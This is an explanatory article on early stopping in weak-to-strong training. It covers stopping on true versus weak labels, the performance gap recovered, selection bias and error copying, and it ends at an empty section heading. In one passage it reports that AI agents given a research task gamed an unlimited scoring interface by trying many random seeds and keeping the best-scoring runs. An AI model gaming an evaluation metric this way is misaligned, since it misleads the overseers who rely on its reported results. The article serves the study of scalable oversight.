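# Early stopping on true labels and on weak labels in weak-to-strong training

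## What are the two stopping rules, and where do they come from?

In early stopping, a researcher saves copies of a machine-learning model during training, scores each copy on examples kept out of the training, and keeps the one with the best score, which is often not the last. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the answers of a less capable one, so the researcher can score the copies against either the correct answers (true labels) or the less capable model's answers (weak labels), some of which are wrong. The researcher may end up keeping a different copy depending on which labels are used, and the copy that scores best on the true labels can be noticeably more accurate than the one that scores best on the weak labels. Researchers built weak-to-strong training as a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and those people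 would not have the true labels.

### Early stopping in ordinary training

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. After each batch of labelled examples, the training process changes the weights slightly to move the network's outputs toward the labels. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The error on the training examples usually keeps falling as training continues, but the error on other examples often falls for a while and then rises. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a practical guide to the technique, describes a network that "seems to get better and better" by its training error while it actually gets worse on new examples. This is called overfitting, and it happens when the network begins to fit peculiarities of its training set that do not hold elsewhere.

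*Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, reports that networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples first and mislabelled ones only later, so stopping at the right moment can prevent much of the damage from wrong labels. The chapter describes early stopping as crucial when labels are noisy, but unlikely to help much when the labels are clean and the classes fully separable.

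The basic procedure in Prechelt's guide has four steps:

1. Split the data into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one.
2. Train on the training set only, and measure the error on the validation set every so often, say after every fifth epoch.
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Go back to the weights from that previous check.

Step 4 requires a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Step 3 stops real training runs too early, because validation error fluctuates. One of Prechelt's curves has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins, and the lowest comes at epoch 205, long after the error first rises. The usual remedy is to stop only after a set number of consecutive checks without a new best score. The researcher chooses this number, which is called the patience. With a patience of 20 epochs and a best score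 at epoch 50, training would run to epoch 70, and the researcher would then return to the checkpoint from epoch 50.

The term "early stopping" tends to blur two decisions, when to halt training and which checkpoint to keep. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates them. In what it calls post-hoc checkpoint selection, training runs to its planned end and the researcher then picks the best checkpoint from the whole run. In patience-based stopping, the same score also ends the run, which saves computation but rules out any better checkpoint that would have come later. In Keras, a widely used programming library, *EarlyStopping* halts training but by default keeps the weights from the last step, and the user has to turn on the option that restores the best ones. The two rules that matter for weak-to-strong training are about which checkpoint to keep. To "stop on" a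 set of labels means to keep the checkpoint that scores best against them, whether or not training continued past it.

An experimenter also needs a third set of examples, the test set. The chosen checkpoint's validation score tends to be slightly too high, because the checkpoint was chosen for that score, and a fresh set gives a fairer estimate. Apicella and colleagues do look up the best test score that any checkpoint in a run reached, but only afterwards, to measure how much accuracy they lost by choosing on validation score. Ground-truth stopping, in the weak-to-strong experiments, in effect uses the best test score to choose the checkpoint.

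### The weak-to-strong experiment

The weak-to-strong setting comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. The standard way to make language models behave as people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kinds they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and nobody can reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), describes humans as "weak supervisors" of such models.

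Nobody could run that experiment directly in 2023, so the team used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. They hoped the larger model had already learned most of the relevant ability in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The labels would then only have to indicate which task to perform, and some wrong labels might do little harm. The worry was that the larger model would learn to predict the small model's answers, errors included. Theorists have since proposed several reasons why the approach might work. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three groups: the student has more capacity than its teacher, its training is more heavily regularised (held back from fitting the labels closely), or it stops training before it has fully learned the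 teacher's errors.

The researchers train three models for each task. The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model fine-tuned (trained further, on one task) with true labels. Its answers to a new batch of questions are the weak labels. The *strong student* is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned only on those weak labels. The third model, used for comparison, is the same larger pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels instead. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could have reached with perfect supervision.

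Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so they could test many different gaps in compute between supervisor and student. They tested the models on three kinds of task: 22 language datasets, all converted to binary classification; chess puzzles, where the model must give the best next move; and reward modelling, where it must predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

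The analogy fails if true labels leak into the student's training data. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half, and had it label the other. If the supervisor had labelled its own training examples, it could have repeated true labels from memory, and the weak labels would have overstated its ability. For a similar reason, they kept related examples, such as several questions with the same premise, in the same half. The student trained on "soft" weak labels, which are the supervisor's probabilities (70% yes, for instance) instead of a flat yes or no.

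EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, lists the data as four separate sets:

| Set | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | True | Train the weak supervisor |
| Student's training set | Weak | Train the strong student |
| Validation set | Weak | Choose the student's checkpoint |
| Test set | True | Score the finished models |

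Training the ceiling model also requires true labels. The experimenter holds all of these true labels. The ones used to train the supervisor stand for whatever gave a human overseer an imperfect grasp of the task, and the ones in the test set let someone outside the simulation measure how well the student performs. The simulated overseer has the data in the two middle rows of the table. There is no validation set with true labels, and when Burns and colleagues wanted to stop on true labels, they used the test labels.

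The design is still in use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents at Anthropic a version of it as a research problem, with separate training sets for teacher and student and the same measure of success.

### Performance gap recovered

That measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

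The denominator is the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and PGR is the share of that gap that the student closes. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. A student that only matches its supervisor's accuracy, for example by copying all of its answers, has a PGR of 0, and a less accurate student has a negative PGR.

PGR depends on the performance measure used to calculate it. Burns and colleagues mostly use accuracy, the share of correct answers, while EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A PGR of 50% therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

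### The two rules

Let $t$ be the number of training steps that the student has taken. Two quantities describe the checkpoint at step $t$:

- $A(t)$ is its accuracy, the share of held-out examples on which its answer matches the true label.
- $G(t)$ is its agreement with the supervisor, the share of held-out examples on which its answer matches the weak label.

Training on weak labels pushes $G$ up. It has no direct hold on $A$, which can rise along with $G$ for a while and then turn down. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this late slide back toward the supervisor's level as a widely documented pattern. Each quantity gives a stopping rule:

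$$t_A = \arg\max_t A(t) \qquad\qquad t_G = \arg\max_t G(t)$$

*Ground-truth stopping* keeps the checkpoint at $t_A$, where accuracy against the true labels is highest. *Weak-label stopping* keeps the checkpoint at $t_G$, where agreement with the supervisor is highest. Burns and colleagues normally used weak-label stopping on the language tasks, in runs of up to two epochs. For chess (five epochs) and reward modelling (one epoch), they normally used the final checkpoint as the student, with no early stopping. They also used ground-truth stopping as a diagnostic, and wrote that it "cheats".

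An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong ceiling is 80%. The researcher saves four checkpoints of the student:

| Step | Accuracy $A(t)$ | Agreement $G(t)$ | PGR | Which rule keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 70% | 20% | Neither |
| 200 | 68% | 76% | 40% | Ground-truth stopping |
| 600 | 66% | 84% | 30% | Weak-label stopping |
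| 800 | 65% | 83% | 25% | Neither (final checkpoint) |

The final checkpoint covers 5 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a PGR of 25%. Weak-label stopping gives 6 of 20, or 30%, and ground-truth stopping gives 8 of 20, or 40%. The *stopping gap* is the PGR under ground-truth stopping minus the PGR under weak-label stopping, here 10 percentage points.

In this example, weak-label stopping does catch ordinary overfitting. Between steps 600 and 800, the student begins to memorise oddities of its own training examples, and its agreement on held-out examples falls from 84% to 83%. The larger loss comes between steps 200 and 600, when accuracy drops from 68% to 66% while agreement rises by eight points. A researcher who watched only $G$ would think the student was still improving.

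Some care is needed in reading a stopping gap. The supervisor's accuracy cancels out of the numerator when one PGR is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\text{stopping gap} = \frac{A(t_A) - A(t_G)}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

In the example, two points of accuracy become ten points of PGR because the denominator is 20 points. If the ceiling were 70% instead of 80%, the same two points of accuracy would produce a stopping gap of 20 points. The gain from ground-truth stopping also depends on the baseline. In the example, it is 15 points of PGR over the final checkpoint but only 10 over weak-label stopping. If the same examples are used both to find $t_A$ and to measure $A$, the stopping gap cannot be negative, since $A(t_A)$ is by definition the highest accuracy in the run.

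When a task is too hard for people to check, an overseer cannot use ground-truth stopping, because computing $A(t)$ requires the correct answers. The overseer can still use weak-label stopping, which requires only the supervisor's answers to some questions that the student did not train on.

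## How large is the difference, and how far can the figures be trusted?

On 22 language datasets, ground-truth stopping gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than weak-label stopping and about 15 points higher than the final checkpoint. Burns and colleagues published these figures in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since. The difference is probably real but somewhat smaller than these figures, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate its performance.

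### The 2023 measurements

Burns and colleagues compared the PGR under ground-truth stopping with the PGR at the end of training. For the language tasks, they also compared it with the PGR under weak-label stopping. The table gives the gains in percentage points of PGR, the length of training, and the checkpoint the team normally kept.

| Task | Planned training | Checkpoint normally kept | Gain from ground-truth stopping over the final checkpoint | Gain over weak-label stopping |
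|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | 2 epochs | Best agreement with held-out weak labels | About 15 | About 10 |
| Reward modelling | 1 epoch | Final | About 5 | Not reported |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs | Final | Not reported | Not reported |

The two language figures imply that stopping on weak labels improved on the final checkpoint by about 5 points. This rule, the one available to an overseer, therefore gave roughly a third of the improvement possible from stopping on true labels.

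The number 15 appears twice in these results, for different comparisons. Across all pairs of models, 15 points is the gain over the final checkpoint. For pairs in which the student is much larger than its supervisor, 15 points is the gain over weak-label stopping, which is the stopping gap. (Burns and colleagues cut that second figure to about 5 with a training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers.)

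The paper is slightly inconsistent about which stopping rule produced its main language results. Its training details describe weak-label stopping, but a passage on how often students agree with their supervisors describes the students as trained without early stopping. If the training details are right, the main language results already include the 5 points from weak-label stopping, while the chess and reward modelling results do not. This hardly changes the comparison between tasks, because the largest students often recovered more than 50% of the gap on the language tasks, while students usually recovered only about 10% on reward modelling.

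The language figures are also based on medians over all pairs of models and all datasets. A difference between medians can be large even when most students gain nothing. Suppose three students finish training with PGRs of 10%, 30% and 50%, and their best checkpoints reach 10%, 45% and 50%. The median rises by 15 points, but only one student improves. So the 15-point figure is a poor forecast of the gain in any particular run, especially because the gain varies with the sizes of the two models.

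### Larger students lose more

When the student and its weak supervisor in Burns and colleagues' experiments were close in size, the student's accuracy on the true labels typically rose throughout training. The final checkpoint was therefore about the best one, and using true labels to decide when to stop improved accuracy little. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

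A student in its first epoch has not yet seen any training example twice, so the fall cannot be overfitting in the usual sense of memorising repeated examples. Burns and colleagues attribute it to the student learning its supervisor's errors. A short training run does not prevent the fall, since one epoch of reward modelling took the larger students past their peak.

The overall stopping gap of 10 points therefore combines pairs that lose little with pairs that lose more. The decline also may not appear on every dataset. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical paper, states that early stopping helped in the 2023 experiments on reward modelling and a subset of the language tasks.

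### Reward modelling

A gain of 5 PGR points on reward modelling is a very small gain in accuracy, at most 0.6 points. Burns and colleagues plot the accuracies of all the supervisors, students and ceilings for this task on an axis from 60% to 72%, so a supervisor and its ceiling can be at most 12 points apart, and 5% of that is 0.6 points. The curves that show accuracy rising and falling during training fit on an axis from 61% to 65%.

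The gain from ground-truth early stopping did add to the gain from another method, generative finetuning. In this method, the student first learns to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, ignoring which replies people preferred, and only then trains on the weak labels. The first step is meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model before it sees any labels. Generative finetuning alone raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. With ground-truth early stopping as well, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, which Burns and colleagues describe as competitive with the results on language tasks and chess.

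The combined result is roughly the sum of its parts. A baseline of about 10%, plus 10 to 20 points from generative finetuning and about 5 from ground-truth stopping, comes to 25 to 35%. Given how rough these figures are, there is no sign that either method makes the other more effective. Generative finetuning also improves models trained on true labels, but the comparison accounts for this because the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

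### Why the best score is too high

Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their best test accuracies "may slightly overstate accuracy, due to noisy evaluations". A test set is a finite sample of questions, so each checkpoint's score is partly luck. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to favor one that was lucky on those questions.

An invented example gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose that the test set has 1,000 questions and that the student's true accuracy is 70% at every checkpoint, so that there is nothing to gain from choosing among them. The standard error of one accuracy score is

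$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145,$$

or 1.45 percentage points. If 20 checkpoints had independent errors, the highest of their scores would on average lie about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, which is 2.7 points. The researcher would report a best accuracy of about 72.7% for a student that never exceeded 70%.

Real checkpoints from one run do not have independent errors, because they mostly get the same questions right. If the test set happens to be easy, all of them score too high together, and this shared luck does not make one look better than another. When the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the amount by which the best score overshoots becomes

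$$1.87 \times 1.45 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \ \text{ percentage points.}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.9 points. That correlation means that for any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on about 4% of the questions. The next table converts the overshoot into PGR for two sizes of the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling.

| Correlation between checkpoints' errors | Questions that only one of two checkpoints gets right | Overshoot in accuracy | Overshoot in PGR, ceiling 10 points above supervisor | Overshoot in PGR, ceiling 20 points above supervisor |
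|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 2.7 points | 27 points | 14 points |
| 0.8 | 8.4% | 1.2 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 4.2% | 0.9 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| 0.95 | 2.1% | 0.6 points | 6 points | 3 points |

With a correlation of 0.9 and a ceiling 10 points above the supervisor, chance alone would produce an apparent stopping gap of 9 PGR points, nearly as large as the 10 points that Burns and colleagues report.

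The stopping gap includes all of this overshoot, because neither the final checkpoint nor the weak-label checkpoint was chosen for its score on the true test labels, so their scores are not inflated in the same way. The 5-point advantage of weak-label stopping over the final checkpoint is therefore free of this bias, which affects only the comparisons with ground-truth stopping.

Averaging over many runs does not reduce the overshoot, because it pushes every run's result in the same direction. The error bars that Burns and colleagues give for the language tasks show the standard error across pairs of models and datasets, which shrinks as the number of runs grows even though the overshoot does not. Because they had checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. This guards against methods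 that suit only the datasets used in development, but it does not affect the choice of checkpoint, because ground-truth stopping uses the test labels in every run.

The example overstates the problem because its accuracy curve is flat. If one checkpoint is several points better than the rest, the researcher will usually pick it, and luck will matter little. Enlarging the test set to 10,000 questions would also reduce the overshoot, from 0.9 to 0.3 points at a correlation of 0.9. The number of checkpoints matters less, since going from 20 to 100 would raise the overshoot by about a third.

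### How PGR magnifies small differences

Results on open models show that a small number of answers can change PGR considerably. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems. Their method first trains the student only on answers that the smaller model gives consistently, then has the improved student answer the remaining questions. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the method raised the student's accuracy from 16.8% to 21.8%, a gain of 25 correct answers. PGR rose from 65.85% to 126.83%, which means the student was more accurate than its supposed ceiling.

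Those figures imply that only 8.2 points of accuracy separated the supervisor from the ceiling. One extra correct answer out of 500 therefore adds 2.4 PGR points, and four answers correct by chance would add as much as the stopping gap on the language tasks. The standard error of the 16.8% score is about 1.7 points of accuracy, or 20 points of PGR.

Shi and colleagues always trained for two epochs and did not compare stopping rules, but a similar choice among noisy scores affects one of their other results. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they tried four thresholds for how consistent an answer had to be. The final accuracies were 80.89%, 81.50%, 81.19% and 80.74%, and the headline PGR of 120.50% comes from the highest. The average of the four is about 0.4 points below the highest, which is equivalent to between 7 and 8 points of PGR. That difference may come partly from a better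 threshold and partly from luck.

The problem gets worse when someone can consult the true labels as often as they like. Wen and colleagues let their AI agents submit unlimited predictions and receive the PGR each time. Agents exploited this by trying different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, and picking the ones that scored well. The researchers found that capping submissions suppressed such behaviour only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

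### How much of the stopping gap is luck?

Luck cannot easily explain how the gap varies with model size. The overshoot in PGR should be largest when the ceiling is only slightly above the supervisor, because PGR divides by the difference between them and a small divisor magnifies any error. That difference is usually small when the two models are close in size, but Burns and colleagues found the largest stopping gaps among pairs that were far apart in size.

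The shape of the accuracy curves is further evidence. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would make a flat curve appear to have a peak, but it would not produce the early rise and later fall that Burns and colleagues saw repeatedly in the larger students.

The size of the gap is harder to estimate. For a pair of models of very different size, with a ceiling 20 points above the supervisor, luck could account for up to about 4 of the 15 points, leaving 11, assuming the same test set and correlation as in the example. For a pair with a ceiling only 10 points above its supervisor, luck could account for most or all of a 10-point gap. These corrections depend on invented values for the number of questions, the number of checkpoints and the correlation, so they should not replace the published figures. But they suggest that the result for large size differences is more reliable than the overall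 figure of 10.

### Measuring the gap without the bias

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of true labels and score it on another, the same separation of validation and test data that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, recommends for ordinary training. With 1,000 questions that have true labels, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves of 500, keeping related questions in the same half.
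2. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the first half.
3. Record that checkpoint's accuracy on the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the two results.
5. Measure the weak-label checkpoint's accuracy on all the questions, subtract it from that average, and divide by the distance between supervisor and ceiling.

In the flat-curve example with a correlation of 0.9, the accuracy of the best of 20 checkpoints would appear about 1.2 points too high on the half used to choose it. On the other half, its expected accuracy would be 70%, the same as every other checkpoint's. The spurious stopping gap of 9 PGR points would disappear, apart from random error in either direction.

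The split-half method errs slightly the other way. With only 500 questions to choose by, the experimenter will sometimes miss the true peak, so the result tends to fall a little below it. Let $\hat{t}$ be the checkpoint chosen on one half, and let $\hat{A}(t)$ be the accuracy measured on the whole test set, as opposed to the true accuracy $A(t)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(\hat{t}\,)\big] \;\le\; \max_t A(t) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_t \hat{A}(t)\big].$$

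The split-half method estimates the left side, and the usual method estimates the right side. On average, the accuracy of the truly best checkpoint lies between them. Reporting both figures therefore gives the reader a range, and if they are close, selection bias is a minor concern. The split-half figure, unlike the usual one, can be negative. Both figures can be computed from a record of which questions each checkpoint answered correctly, without retraining.

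A single pair of models would still give a noisy estimate. If exactly one of the two checkpoints is right on 4.2% of 1,000 questions, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.65 points. When the ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor, that equals 6.5 PGR points, which is too large to measure a gap of 10 PGR points with confidence. Averaging over many pairs and datasets reduces this kind of error because it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

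### Later studies on open models

Work on open models supports the claim that long training can hurt the student, but it does not appear to measure the stopping gap. The most relevant result comes from *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), where Pythia students with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters became less accurate when trained for more epochs, and their accuracy moved toward that of the weak model. Their calibration error also fell, meaning that the probabilities they gave more closely matched how often they were right.

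This is useful independent evidence because it compares training runs of different lengths and doesn't rely on the highest score within each run. The models are also small, which suggests that a student may lose accuracy in long enough training even if it isn't millions of times larger than its supervisor. But comparing shorter and longer training does not measure how much better a researcher would have done with true labels than with weak labels.

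EleutherAI came closer to the original design, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B for up to three epochs and early stopping on weak labels. Its researchers found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement, but did not report a score for the checkpoint that was best on true labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extended the same setup to 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks to test whether similarity between the two models predicts how much the student gains. Wen and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of Qwen models, and their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. None of these studies seems to compare the two stopping rules directly.

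These open-model pairs would also be a weak test of the largest effects reported in 2023, because their supervisors and students are much closer in compute. EleutherAI estimates that pretraining compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, which gives its student about 256 times its supervisor's compute. The most unequal pairs in the 2023 experiments differed by a factor of about ten million. The supervisors in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion, so the largest compute ratio by the same estimate was about 81. If the pattern from the GPT-4 family holds for open models, pairs this close should show a smaller stopping gap than the 15 points Burns and colleagues found for large differences in size.

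## Why does accuracy fall while agreement with the supervisor rises?

Late in training, a student can begin to repeat its supervisor's mistakes on questions it would have answered correctly earlier. Each repeated mistake lowers its accuracy on the true labels and raises its agreement with the weak labels. Early stopping on weak labels then keeps the later checkpoint, even though the earlier one was more accurate.

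### Splitting the scores by whether the supervisor is right

Take questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Three numbers determine both of a checkpoint's scores:

- $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy.
- $c$ is the student's accuracy on the questions that the supervisor gets right.
- $e$ is the student's accuracy on the questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. Where the supervisor is wrong, only one wrong answer exists, so the student agrees with the supervisor exactly when the student is wrong too. Accuracy $A$ and agreement $G$ are therefore

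$$A = wc + (1-w)e \qquad\qquad G = wc + (1-w)(1-e).$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 held-out questions, and compare two invented checkpoints of one student:

| Checkpoint | Correct where supervisor is right (700) | Correct where supervisor is wrong (300) | Accuracy $A$ | Agreement $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 630 ($c = 0.90$) | 150 ($e = 0.50$) | 78% | 78% |
| Later | 665 ($c = 0.95$) | 60 ($e = 0.20$) | 72.5% | 90.5% |

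Between the two checkpoints, the student gains 35 correct answers where the supervisor is right and loses 90 where the supervisor is wrong, so its accuracy drops by 5.5 points. Its agreement with the supervisor rises by 12.5 points because the 35 new correct answers and the 90 new mistakes all match the weak labels. Early stopping on weak labels therefore keeps the later checkpoint. With a strong ceiling of 90%, that choice would cut PGR from 40% to 12.5%.

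Writing $\Delta$ for the change from one checkpoint to the next gives the general rule:

$$\Delta A = w\,\Delta c + (1-w)\,\Delta e \qquad\qquad \Delta G = w\,\Delta c - (1-w)\,\Delta e.$$

An improvement in $c$ raises both scores equally, while a fall in $e$ lowers accuracy and raises agreement by the same amount. So accuracy falls while agreement rises when $e$ is falling and the loss on the supervisor's errors, $(1-w)|\Delta e|$, is larger than any change on the examples it labels correctly, $w|\Delta c|$. The supervisor's accuracy sets the weights $w$ and $1-w$. If the supervisor in the example were right 90% of the time, the same changes in $c$ and $e$ would raise the student's accuracy from 86% to 87.5%.

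An overseer sees only $G$, which does not determine $A$. Even an overseer who knew that the supervisor was right 70% of the time could not calculate the student's accuracy from an agreement of 78%. The student might have copied all of the supervisor's errors and be right only 48% of the time, or it might have kept all of the supervisor's correct answers, corrected most of the errors, and be right 92% of the time.

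The formula for $A$ holds for any number of possible answers, but the formula for $G$ changes when there are more than two. In chess, for example, a student can miss the best move without choosing the supervisor's move, so $1-e$ is replaced by the share of the supervisor's errors on which the student makes the *same* wrong choice.

### Why held-out weak labels miss the decline

A validation set exposes ordinary overfitting because new examples do not share the quirks of the training examples. But when the supervisor labels both sets, its biases appear in both. If it tends to label long answers as correct, a student that learns to do the same scores better on the validation set.

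More training data usually reduces ordinary overfitting, but it also makes it easier for the student to learn the patterns in its supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and end with a PGR of zero.

Real training runs contain some of each problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports students' accuracy on questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the same strong model got right when trained on true labels. Accuracy was 56% on the students' own training set and 71.9% on the test set. Each question had two possible answers, so the students matched the supervisor's error 44% of the time on training questions and 28% of the time on new ones. The 16-point difference is memorisation that did not carry over to new questions, while the 28%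 did carry over and would count as correct if the students were scored on held-out weak labels.

But some of the matches in that 28% are probably chance rather than copying, because about 10% of predictions changed when the researchers merely trained on true labels from the other half of the data.

### Errors that a student can predict

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students, depending on whether the student can predict when they will be wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this directly. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained only simple linear classifiers on them. The supervisors could use some of the features and the student could use all of them, so by construction the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. They compared three kinds of weak labels:

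- **Predictable errors.** With labels straight from such a supervisor, the student barely improved on it. Its agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy, so it was reproducing errors.
- **Random errors.** The researchers flipped true labels at random until they were exactly as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than its labels, because there was no pattern in the errors for it to learn.
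- **A mixture.** The researchers took the labels of one supervisor and added random flips. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of the same filtering. They study students that are linear in the labels, a class that includes linear classifiers on fixed features but excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. In the simplest case, with unlimited data, the student's predictions are the closest match to the weak labels that its features allow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the supervisor's error, as a function of the question, and let $P\varepsilon$ be the part of it that the student's features can express. Measured by mean squared error,

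$$\text{student's error} = \text{error of the same student trained on true labels} + \lVert P\varepsilon \rVert^2.$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can express and none of the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In another example, two situations are identical in everything that can be observed without true labels, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other. An overseer could not tell which situation applied, even with unlimited weak labels.

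How soon accuracy starts to fall also depends on how predictable the errors are. Burns and colleagues built several sets of weak labels for their language datasets, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. Depending on the set, the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, random examples, the examples where the ceiling model was least sure, or those where it was most confidently correct. The resulting PGRs varied widely. The student often improved for a while before it began to learn a real weak model's errors. It much more quickly learned errors on the longest prompts, which follow a very simple rule. When the errors were random, it often kept improving throughout training.

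The early improvement is consistent with networks' tendency to learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves an extreme version of this for a simplified network with abundant data. If training stops at a suitable early point, the student gives the true answer on every training example, including those with wrong labels, so $c$ and $e$ are both 1 on the training set. The paper gives only an informal argument for what happens after that point.

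Image classifiers offer a more realistic example of errors tied to a simple feature. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) used datasets such as Waterbirds, where a bird's background usually reveals its type. Only 5% of the original training images show a bird against the background typical of the other type. Students beat supervisors trained on such unbalanced data on all four datasets when the students' own images were equally unbalanced. Their advantage shrank as the share of unusual images in their data rose toward 50%.

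This result is surprising because balanced data normally makes a classifier rely less on the background. A likely reason is that the supervisor labels the unusual images badly, so adding more of them gives the student more examples of the supervisor's mistake. Adding unusual images did help the student when the supervisor had trained on balanced data, which fits this explanation.

### How many errors do students repeat?

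In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the standard way agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. This held on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. If a supervisor is right on a share $w$ of the questions, a student that repeats none of its errors can agree with it on at most that share, so any agreement above $w$ must come from shared errors.

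The student would have made some of the mistakes it shares with the supervisor anyway. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* helps separate these from copied mistakes by comparing each student with the same model trained on true labels. The table gives averages over all the model pairs and tasks in the study. The shares of questions and the accuracy in the top row are estimates calculated from the paper's average accuracies.

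| Supervisor | Same strong model trained on true labels | Share of test questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | About 76% | About 95% |
| Wrong | Right | About 10% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | About 3% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | About 11% | Roughly 10% |

Combining the rows gives a $c$ of about 0.94 and an $e$ of about 0.40. Copying explains only part of why $e$ is low. Roughly half of the supervisor's errors were on questions that the strong model also missed after training on true labels, and the student almost never got those right. On the rest, it was right nearly three times out of four. These students trained with the confidence objective, which discourages copying, so ordinary training would probably have produced a lower figure.

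The same study found that students gained less from training when their errors resembled the supervisor's from the start. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

Students can resist even very inaccurate labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained Qwen3 and OLMo2 students on the unfiltered answers of the smallest model in each family, using five multiple-choice benchmarks of science and everyday reasoning. The formula for $A$ gives a lower limit on $e$. Since $c$ cannot exceed 1,

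$$e \;\ge\; \frac{A-w}{1-w}.$$

| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student | Student before training | After weak labels | After true labels | Lowest possible $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.6% | Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 70% |
| OLMo2 1B | 43.1% | OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 56% |

Both students got most of the questions right that their supervisors got wrong. But they could already answer many of these correctly before training, and the OLMo2 student still finished 6.5 points below the version trained on true labels. The wrong labels may have erased little of its existing knowledge while preventing most of the improvement that training could have brought.

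A result from Shi and colleagues suggests that wrong labels, rather than a lack of ability, hold students back. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 75.20% on grade-school maths problems after training on all of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. It scored 80.28% after training only on the answers the smaller model gave consistently, which were more often correct. PGR rose from 7.19% to 98.56%. The filter also changed the mix of questions, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to better labels.

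None of these later studies seems to report $c$ and $e$ at each checkpoint, so they show which errors a student shares with its supervisor after training, but not when it acquired them.

### Larger students copy fewer errors

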